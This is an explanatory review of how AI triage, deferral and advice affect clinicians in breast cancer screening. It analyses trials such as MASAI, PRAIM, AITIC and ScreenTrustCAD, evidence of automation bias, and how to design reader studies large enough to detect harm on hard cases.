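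The study also calculates an upper limit, with 99% confidence, for the share of dismissed women who have cancer, which was 0.70% in the first Canadian test. The published figures imply that the model had dismissed about 950 women, one of whom had cancer. The limit of 7 per 1,000 is not far below the overall rate in English screening, where about 9 women per 1,000 have a cancer found. The Canadian dataset had about 25 per 1,000, so the limit applies to that mix of cases and would need recalculating elsewhere.

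The researchers set the threshold using a fifth of the Canadian cases, which contained only 30 cancers. Keeping at least 98% of 30 cancers means keeping all of them, so they set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. When they trained the same model in the usual way and set its threshold like this, it missed the 98% target on the remaining women from the same screening programme. To collect 30 cancers of its own, a clinic with 9 cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen more than 3,000 women and follow them up for long enough to reveal missed cancers.

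### Too few cases to learn each clinician's strengths

A system that learns to defer needs to estimate the probability that a particular clinician will get a particular case wrong. A British screening reader who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 45 women with cancer. If a tenth of those cancers have scores in the range where it is unclear whether the software or the clinician should decide, the system can learn from only four or five of that reader's cancers a year.

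Most systems therefore pool data from many clinicians. CoDoC learns how well readers perform on average. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on British readers whose decisions it had not learned from, and it improved each reader's sensitivity or specificity. But a pooled rule sends strong and weak readers the same cases, even though strong readers should get more.

Zhan's glaucoma system is designed to account for differences between clinicians when choosing among 12 experts. Where it has few decisions from an expert, it relies on average results for similar cases. It also leaves out unavailable experts and avoids sending every case to the best one. The evidence for it is still limited, since one of the three sets of eye images came with no expert decisions and the study had to generate them.

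Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add a third choice. Their system can decide a case itself, pass it to a radiologist, or pass it on with the AI's advice. In principle this is a good answer to the mixed effects of advice, because the radiologist would see advice only where it is likely to help. They tested the system on chest X-ray readings from the experiment that Yu and colleagues analysed.

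The system was right on 97.5% of findings and deferred on 38.2% of cases. Radiologists with AI advice were right on 92.3%, the AI alone on 92.0%, and radiologists alone on 91.9%. Ordinary deferral, without the option of advice, was right on 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

The gain of more than five points is hard to explain. A version of the system that was told only which finding to consider, and nothing about the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. It must have assigned cases by finding, such as leaving one disease to the AI and another to the radiologist, rather than by how difficult the X-ray was. For this to produce the gain, advice would have to make radiologists much better on some findings than both the AI and unadvised radiologists. Yet in the simulated data that the researchers matched to these readings, advised radiologists nearly always performed between the two.

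There were also too few readings from each radiologist to model them individually, so the study merged the readings into one imaginary expert. Merging can remove individual mistakes, and no actual clinician would read like that. The researchers got similar results on two larger datasets, but there they had to simulate both the AI and the readings made with its advice.

### When the reader gets only the hard cases

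Every simulation on past decisions assumes that clinicians would read a deferred case the same way they read it when it was mixed in with ordinary cases. There are good reasons to doubt this. Clinicians would see fewer clearly normal images, more disease, and perhaps fewer obvious cancers, and they would know that each case had been hard for the software to classify.

Software may also need to account for the reader's tiredness. Zhang and colleagues model a person whose accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines with each case read. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Each deferral affects the reader's accuracy on later cases, so the software has to plan ahead. If it has an 80% chance of being right about a case, it should defer to a fresh reader but not to an exhausted one. The researchers report that their method was more accurate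 than existing ones at the same workload.

However, they tested it only on simulated people, whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have read and not on how hard the cases are. Every case is also equally tiring for them. A session of only hard mammograms might tire a real reader faster, or it might hold the reader's attention better than a long run of normal ones.

Deferral also changes how common each diagnosis is among the cases the clinician reads. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung was the rare diagnosis. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung, so the condition was four to five times as common among the deferred cases as in the whole set. Deferring so many of these cases may be right if the model is bad at recognising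 a collapsed lung, but it gives the clinician an unusual mix of patients.

To see how people respond to such a mix, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 galaxy pictures as smooth or not smooth. Unlike the other studies here, this was an experiment on people, though not on clinicians. The pictures came from those a deferral system had handed over. For some participants the two types were equally common, and for others 90% were of one type.

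Participants recognised 62% of smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the pictures, compared with 72% when the split was even and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. In the 90% condition, they recognised 86% of the galaxies that were not smooth, so they called only about 57% of the pictures smooth. They seem to have expected a more even split and adjusted their answers towards it. Consistent with this, when they changed their answer after a long run of identical ones, the new answer was more likely to be wrong.

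Trained readers may behave differently from the participants, who got no feedback and were not told what mix to expect. Mammogram readers know that cancer is rare. Pesenti and colleagues cite research on airport security and mammography in which people tended to miss rare targets, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies. If that effect dominates, readers might become more willing to recall patients, as they may in test sets rich in cancers. Telling readers how common cancer is among the deferred cases might reduce either problem, but the study did not test this.

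When set to reduce recalls, CoDoC with two readers avoided about 8 false recalls per 1,000 women compared with ordinary double reading. Judging by the number of readings, it deferred about a third of the women to the readers. If the readers became slightly more suspicious and needlessly recalled an extra 2.4% of the healthy women in that third, the reduction in false recalls would disappear, though most of the saving in workload would remain.

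## What have trials of AI triage in breast screening shown?

Researchers have mostly tested deferral by simulating it on past decisions, but several screening programmes have used AI for triage, which means deciding how much human reading each new mammogram receives. The best evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in which radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The trial ruled out a large rise in interval cancers but did not show that they fell. Its evidence on difficult cancers is indirect, because the AI sorted mammograms by how suspicious they looked rather than how hard they were to read.

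### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

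Besides routing the mammograms, the AI gave them scores that readers could see in their worklist before opening the images. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas, which readers were supposed to display only after their own reading. The software labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and readers were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

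*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which covered the cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
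| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This result is much better than the older CAD software achieved in population studies, and randomisation makes it more trustworthy. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, measured no more than 20 mm across, and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

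### Did interval cancers fall?

The trial's main question was whether AI-supported screening leads to many more interval cancers. Before it began, the researchers decided that up to 20% more would be acceptable, given the reading it would save. AI-supported screening would count as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a larger increase. The calculation uses the ratio of the two rates:

ratio = (82 ÷ 53,043) ÷ (93 ÷ 52,872) ≈ 0.88

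95% interval = 0.88 multiplied or divided by e^(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18

The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. It would have to be below 1 to show a fall in interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which would mean about 17 more interval cancers in the AI group. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of 11 or more interval cancers between the groups about two times in five (p = 0.41).

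The trial also passed the test fairly narrowly. By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.20.

The 12% difference was not statistically significant, as an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, points out. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a reduction caused by AI. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues acknowledge the trial was too small to show superiority. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%.

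The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive molecular subtypes (43, compared with 59). The difference is encouraging, but a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in nine, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it mostly reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here means screen-detected cancers divided by screen-detected plus interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

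Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. If both figures are right, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Many would probably have been found at the next screen, so finding them earlier may help, but some might never have harmed the woman. That possibility is less worrying because the AI group had no more low-grade in-situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

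### A risk score does not measure difficulty

The score shows how suspicious the AI rates a mammogram, which can differ from how hard the mammogram is to read. A large star-shaped tumour will probably score high even though nearly every reader will recall the woman, while a faint tumour that many readers will miss may score low. When a healthy woman's mammogram scores high, it may show a shadow that readers mistake for cancer or one they easily dismiss.

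In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed data from the first 80,000 women and showed how strongly the score separated them by their chance of having a detectable cancer.

| AI score | Human reading | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One reader, no marks | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
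| 8–9 | One reader, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two readers, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

More than half of the cancers that radiologists found were in the 1.2% of women labelled extra high risk. Many of these cancers were presumably obvious, so the second reader often looked at ones the first had already found.

Sorting by suspicion can still be a sensible way to save work. The benefit of a second reader is

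extra cancers found = share of women with cancer × share of cancers the first reader misses × share of those the second reader finds

A risk score estimates only the first term, the probability of cancer, while difficulty affects the other two. But the probability of cancer varies widely, and radiologists found about 370 times as many cancers per 1,000 women at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7. The first reader's miss rate can't vary nearly as much, because it can't exceed 100%. Even if a second reader had found as many additional cancers at scores of 1 to 7 as the first reader found, the extra readings would have found only one cancer per 5,000.

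Single reading disadvantages the few women whose cancers are subtle enough to score low. If any one reader has a 40% chance of spotting such a cancer, two independent readers would find it 64% of the time. The loss in detection in MASAI was probably smaller than this, because second readers in this Swedish region can see the first reader's assessment and so are not independent. But the single reader also knows that the score is low, and at scores of 1 to 7 has no AI marks to help.

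### Cancers that scored low

The trial's results are somewhat reassuring about low-scoring cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. At those rates, 20 to 26 of the 203 cancers found in the comparison group at that stage would have scored below 10. In the AI group, single readers found 36 cancers with scores below 10. So there is no sign that single readers found fewer of these cancers than two readers would have, although the earlier studies covered other populations and the difference could be due to chance.

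Some of the 36 may have been found without the image, because about a quarter of the recalls at scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women reported, such as a lump.

How many cancers the single readers missed matters more, and Norwegian data allow a rough estimate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers* reports 39.4% for another Norwegian sample. If the same proportions held in MASAI, 45 to 50 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have scored below 10 and so had a single reader.

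Across the whole trial, single readers probably found about 50 cancers with low scores. That would be only about half of the low-scoring cancers diagnosed within two years, whereas readers would have found nearly 90% of those with a score of 10.

A second reader would not necessarily have caught the rest. The Norwegian programme uses two readers for every woman, and more than half of its interval cancers still scored below 10. Many of them must have been invisible or not yet present at screening.

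Newer software may not help much with subtle cancers. In the comparison of versions, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers, which readers had missed, stayed at about 45%. A newer version could therefore do better on a test of overall accuracy without making triage safer for subtle cancers.

### Dense breasts, in-situ cancers and lobular cancers

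None of the MASAI results group cancers by how many unaided readers would miss them. The closest available measure of difficulty is breast density, and Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across density and age groups. Hall reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. That counts against the idea that AI helps only with easy mammograms, but few women have breasts this dense, so the figures probably depend on a small number of cancers.

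Radiologists using AI found 68 in-situ cancers, compared with 45 in the group without AI. Yet Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a slightly lower sensitivity for these cancers with AI (90.7%) than without it (91.8%). Sensitivity is misleading here, as it was in the older CAD studies, because few missed in-situ cancers surface within two years. Only 7 did so in the AI group and 4 in the other. For invasive cancers, the published counts give a sensitivity of 78% with AI and 71% without it.

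Lobular cancer may be the most informative subgroup, because it can be subtle on a mammogram. It was the only main type of invasive cancer that radiologists found less often with AI, in 31 women compared with 40. The ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.23, so the difference may well be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study with a similar result, also based on small numbers. They considered whether lobular cancers tend to get low AI scores, but an earlier study did not support that explanation. In the Korean data on second cancers, AI found more lobular cancers than radiologists did.

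### Three changes at once

The two MASAI groups differed in the number of readings women received. Readers in the AI group also knew the AI score and, if it was high, usually had marks to consult. The trial measures the combined effect of these three differences, so it can't show whether single reading missed some cancers while the marks helped readers find more, or whether the scores alone would have produced most of the benefit.

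Readers knew the score by design. Lång and colleagues expected this to make them less inclined to recall women with low scores, which would prevent false alarms, and more inclined to recall women with high scores, which would prevent missed cancers. But it could also make readers miss more cancers among women with low scores and raise more false alarms among those with high scores.

Lång and colleagues argue that no harmful automation bias appeared, because the overall rate of false alarms did not change. This is weak evidence, since fewer false alarms at low scores could have offset more at high scores, and a cancer missed because of a low score would not count as a false alarm. With AI, readers recalled about 1.1% of healthy women with scores of 1 to 9 and 7.8% of those with a score of 10. Nobody can say how these figures compare with ordinary reading, because the researchers did not run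 the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial.

The team is doing this now. Lång told Allegretto that they will compare the two groups at low and high scores, and will review the interval cancers to see which were visible. This should show whether AI-supported screening does worse at low scores, but it won't separate the effect of having one reader from the effect of that reader knowing the score.

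The increase in detection in the trial was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall, so it must have been well over 29% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and perhaps came to trust it more. But detection in the comparison group dropped towards the end, which made the late gain look larger and suggests that chance played a part.

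### Other ways to divide the reading

Other prospective studies have used different routing rules. In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI could influence their attention but not the number of readers. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. In-situ cancers accounted for much of the increase, and the rise in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant. The increase in detection was similar in dense and non-dense breasts.

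PRAIM was not randomised, and its result depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Cancer was therefore more common among the mammograms read without it. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI viewer and 6.0 without it, a difference of 8% rather than the published 17.6%.

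PRAIM provides direct but imperfect evidence about cancers in mammograms that the AI classified as normal, because the software also classified the comparison group's mammograms. Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 women whose mammograms were tagged "normal". In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 women whose mammograms the AI had classified the same way. At that rate, radiologists using the viewer would have found about 36, so the tag may have caused them to miss about 16 cancers.

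This is open to doubt because the difference is barely statistically significant and the radiologists' choices may have made the two sets of women different. If the tag had reassured radiologists too much, they should also have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more (12.3 per 1,000 versus 10.8). Even if the loss was real, it was much smaller than the 204 cancers diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert.

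A Spanish study, AITIC, compared ordinary double reading of mammograms with an AI strategy. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* explains that under the AI strategy, nobody read the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that the researchers evaluated the examinations of 31,301 women both ways. With the AI strategy, workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

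The recall rate in AITIC rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to pass the study's non-inferiority test. The increases in detection and recall came from ordinary mammograms, while both rates barely changed for tomosynthesis. AITIC used the same software version as MASAI, where dismissing everyone with a score of 1 to 7 would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers found among the first 80,000 women.

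In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. This keeps the AI from influencing the first readings, but it adds discussions and doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading unless the AI replaces one of them.

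| Study | Who reads | When readers see AI output | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (randomised) | One reader at scores 1–9, two at 10 | Score at the start, marks after first look | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| PRAIM (radiologists chose) | Two readers for everyone | "Normal" tag at the start, alert after a negative reading | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
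| AITIC (both strategies for each woman) | Nobody if low risk, otherwise two | During reading | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| ScreenTrustCAD (both strategies for each woman) | AI and one reader, compared with two readers | At the consensus discussion | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI |

Comparing the rows cannot show which rule is best, because the populations and recall practices differ so much. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that only one randomised trial has shown increased detection, and that it took place in one country with one AI system.

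Thresholds may not transfer well either. The developers had calibrated the MASAI software to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of women, but only 7.2% received one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold for Google's system also needed resetting when researchers ran it at 12 British sites without letting it affect care.

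### Cancers that AI flagged and readers dismissed

A high score helps only if readers act on it. In MASAI, readers recalled 38.9% of the women labelled extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, readers recalled 189 from this group, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301 women in the group, and the published results do not show how many of them later had an interval cancer. If the Norwegian proportions applied to MASAI, 32 to 37 of all the interval cancers in the AI group would have had a score of 10. In those cases, readers would have had both a warning and a second opinion and still not recalled the woman.

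In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after judging a mammogram unsuspicious, and rejected 1,156 of them. About 19% of the alerts they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. If even 2% of the rejected alerts had marked a cancer, radiologists would have dismissed about 23 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say only follow-up over two to three years can show whether the rejections were right.

ScreenTrustCAD provides the clearest comparison between mammograms flagged by radiologists and those flagged by AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports these figures for mammograms that went to a consensus discussion.

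| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by AI, but cancer was far more common among the recalled women whom only AI had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) emphasise this higher yield from AI flags in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. The higher yield suggests, but doesn't prove, that radiologists were too sceptical of the AI. They may have picked out the few AI-flagged women who really had cancer and correctly dismissed the rest.

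The third row supports using low scores to reduce reading. Among women whom both radiologists flagged but the AI did not, only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. But this row includes only women whom radiologists flagged, so it leaves out any subtle cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

Radiologists are right to dismiss many high AI scores. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined Norwegian mammograms that AI scored in the top 5% but both radiologists had judged negative. The women remained free of cancer through two more screening rounds. If radiologists had to recall everyone with a high score, they would recall such women too.

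## How should advice be shown and tested so that gains on some cases do not hide harm on others?

Most clinicians who use an aid still read every case themselves, but the timing and form of the advice can change, as can the choice of cases it is shown for. Showing advice late tends to reduce both the harm it does when wrong and the benefit when right. The best arrangement therefore depends on how often the aid is right about a given kind of case, and few studies measure this for hard cases.

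### Before or after a first judgement

The US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to look at a mammogram without CAD prompts before they see it with them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a test of this rule at the University of Warwick. Twenty briefly trained students looked for cancers that the researcher had pasted into 100 of 1,000 mammograms. The prompts marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and were absent for 20.

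Students missed 29% of the cancers when prompts appeared with the image and 21% when prompts appeared after a first answer, with no significant difference in false alarms. But they missed fewer of the correctly marked cancers with immediate prompts (6%) than with late ones (11%).

So the advantage of late prompts depends on how often the software is right. With late prompts, students missed 5 percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers than with immediate prompts, so they must have missed about 15 to 28 points fewer of the others, depending on how the paper averaged its figures. If students responded to more accurate software in the same way, immediate prompts would lead to fewer misses once the software correctly marked more than about 74% to 85% of cancers.

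Experts show a weaker version of the same trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who saw the output at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. For those who saw it later, the figures were 94% and 66%. With so few readers, either difference between the groups could be due to chance.

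The radiologists who saw the AI's output late hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The order seemed to matter mainly for difficult findings. When the AI flagged a type of finding that radiologists often disagree about, 73% of those who saw the flag at once reported the finding, compared with 64% of those who saw the flag later. The two groups barely differed on other findings.

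Judging a case before seeing the advice does not always protect a reader, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before their own reading, and wrongly revised their answer in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. The 36.1% probably includes cases in which they would have chosen the wrong category anyway, so late advice may have done at least as much harm in this experiment. A one-category shift is easier to accept than a change from healthy to diseased.

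Expecting prompts may also weaken a reader's first judgement. The Warwick paper cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected prompts looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared than readers without CAD did.

### Advice on request

A reader can also ask for advice about one spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) tested a workstation that displayed no prompts until the reader clicked on a suspicious area. If CAD had marked that area, the workstation showed its outline and a score for how suspicious it was. This was meant to help readers judge what they had already noticed, without distracting them with false prompts elsewhere.

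Nine readers, four of them screening radiologists, read 120 cases with and without the system. Forty of the cases had a cancer that the original screening readers had missed but that was visible in retrospect. Readers correctly located an average of 25.1% of cancers without the system and 34.8% with it, while recalling fewer than 10% of healthy women. Reading time hardly changed.

This is a large gain on cancers that people had found hard. But CAD had marked 33 of the 40, a much higher share than the 9 of 20 missed cancers it marked in the British trial, so the display alone may not explain the result. Most of the gain also came from the non-radiologists, who improved from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, and the one who had done best without CAD got worse. One reader is weak evidence, but the change was in the same direction as in the British trial.

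Advice shown only on request cannot help with a cancer the reader never notices. On average, the radiologists neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 of CAD's 41 correct marks. A formula that averaged each reader's score for a finding with CAD's score would have raised the radiologists' result to 32.7%, slightly more than they achieved when they decided for themselves how to use CAD's scores.

People may also not ask for advice that is shown only on request. In another Warwick experiment, students could call up the prompts after giving a first answer, but did so for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

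### Advice only when it is likely to help

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for showing advice only above a confidence threshold, because clinicians must check every suggestion and a confident wrong one can mislead them. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses a second model to decide which predictions to hide. Its results come from simulated clinicians, so they depend on an assumption about how people react when advice is missing.

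*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group saw every score. For the other group, the software hid the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions whose scores the software hid from the second group or would have hidden from the first.

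| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. This resembles the problem of the missing CAD prompt.

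The comparison with no AI is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups, because everyone did the cases without AI first and practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and a real system would not have those. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher when scores were hidden, compared with 13 points higher among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

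Software can instead show its uncertainty. In conformal prediction, it gives a set of possible diagnoses rather than one, and a chosen share of these sets, such as 90%, are expected to contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory does not settle how a person should best use such a set. The 90% is also an average over cases. If a fifth of the cases are harder, sets that contain the right answer for 95% of the easier cases but only 70% of the harder ones still meet the target.

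### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found no sign that a less prescriptive format makes advice safer on hard cases by forcing clinicians to think. They gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

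| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendation was significantly better than the list of options to avoid, but its advantage over no advice could be chance (p = 0.077). It is still surprising that such poor advice did no visible harm, because these physicians would have lost about one point if they had accepted right and wrong advice as often as the pathologists in the lung tissue trial did.

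One explanation is that the clinicians could follow the advice partway. When the recommended dose was poor, they tended to choose an adjacent dose, which was often a good choice. A mammogram reader can't do this, because the only options are to recall the woman or not.

### Telling readers how the aid fails

Warnings are very easy to add, but the evidence for them is modest. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told some students that CAD greatly helps people find cancers and others that it could cause them to miss one. The difference in framing had no effect. In a second experiment, they used stronger messages. They told one group to use the prompts, and told the other that the prompts were often wrong and to ignore them.

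Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. The warned students raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers when a prompt was in the wrong place, but they did no better on cancers without any prompt. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, which is closer to real screening, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Prompts still influenced even the students told to ignore them.

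Every student received one of the two messages, so some of the difference could come from the encouragement making students rely on CAD more. It also makes little sense for a hospital to buy an aid and tell its staff to ignore it. A more useful warning would name the kinds of case on which the aid fails, but someone would first have to measure its performance on them.

### A study that could find the harm

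Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a reader study with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which AI had missed the cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the cancers AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In a clinic where AI missed a tenth of cancers, a 32-point loss on those cancers would lower average sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset this and the average would not show the loss.

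To find such a loss on hard cases, researchers would first have a separate panel read all the cases without the aid, and use the panel's errors to measure difficulty. They would publish the boundary between easier and harder cases before the main study began. To compare readers by skill as well, they would measure skill on a different set of cases. The reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues had none of these safeguards.

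In the main study, each reader would judge every case with and without the aid, several weeks apart and in random order. The researchers would report aided and hindered decisions separately for each group of cases. They would also need some repeat readings without the aid to measure how often readers change their minds anyway. Suppose two unaided readings differ on 25% of hard cancers, 12.5% in each direction. If 12.5% of decisions are aided and 17.5% are hindered when readers use the aid, the extra 5 percentage points of hindered decisions are the likely harm.

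Researchers would then reweight the results to match the clinic's own mix of easier and harder cancers, as in the earlier example of invented clinics. The same panel should grade a sample of the clinic's cancers, because otherwise researchers would have to guess the share of harder ones. Researchers should calculate results for healthy women separately.

### How many hard cancers and readers?

Suppose an aid lowers sensitivity on hard cancers by 5 points because it turns 12.5% of readers' decisions from wrong to right and 17.5% from right to wrong. If every pair of decisions, one with the aid and one without, were independent of the others, about 930 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty readers who each read 47 hard cancers both ways would provide enough pairs.

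But the decisions are not independent. If the aid marks one cancer wrongly, it can mislead every reader who sees it, and some readers rely on the aid more than others. With n hard cancers and m readers,

variance of the average effect = C² ÷ n + R² ÷ m + E² ÷ (n × m)

Here C is how much the aid's effect varies between cancers, R is how much it varies between readers, and E² is the remaining variance of a single pair of decisions. Suppose C is 15 points, as it would be if the aid's effect were a 10-point gain on half of the hard cancers and a 20-point loss on the other half, and R is 5 points. E² is then about 0.27. To detect a 5-point loss, the square root of the variance must be at most 5 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.8 points.

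| Readers | Hard cancers needed |
|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 720 |
| 20 | About 190 |
| 50 | About 105 |
| Unlimited | About 70 |

C and R are guesses, but the assumed rate of changed decisions is realistic. The published interval for the six skilled readers in the British trial implies they changed about 31% of their decisions on harder cancers, if the analysis treated those decisions as independent.

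Ordinary reader studies are much too small to test for harm on hard cases. The interactive CAD study had 9 readers and 40 cancers. The British trial had 50 readers but only 15 harder cancers, enough to detect a loss of about 12 points across all readers. Large screening trials have the same problem. If a tenth of the cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial were hard, each group had about 40 hard cancers, and no woman's mammogram was read both with and without AI, so the trial could detect only a difference of about 30 points or more.

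### Cost and false findings

If a tenth of cancers are hard, researchers would need about 1,900 cancers, roughly the number found by screening 210,000 women, to get 190 hard ones. A panel of 20 would need more than 700 hours in total to read them at 70 seconds each, about the pace of the radiologists in the interactive CAD study. If the final test set had 1,000 cases, each of the 20 main readers would spend about 40 hours reading it twice. Researchers could save time by starting with interval cancers and others that looked subtle, but they would have to correct for that choice when reweighting.

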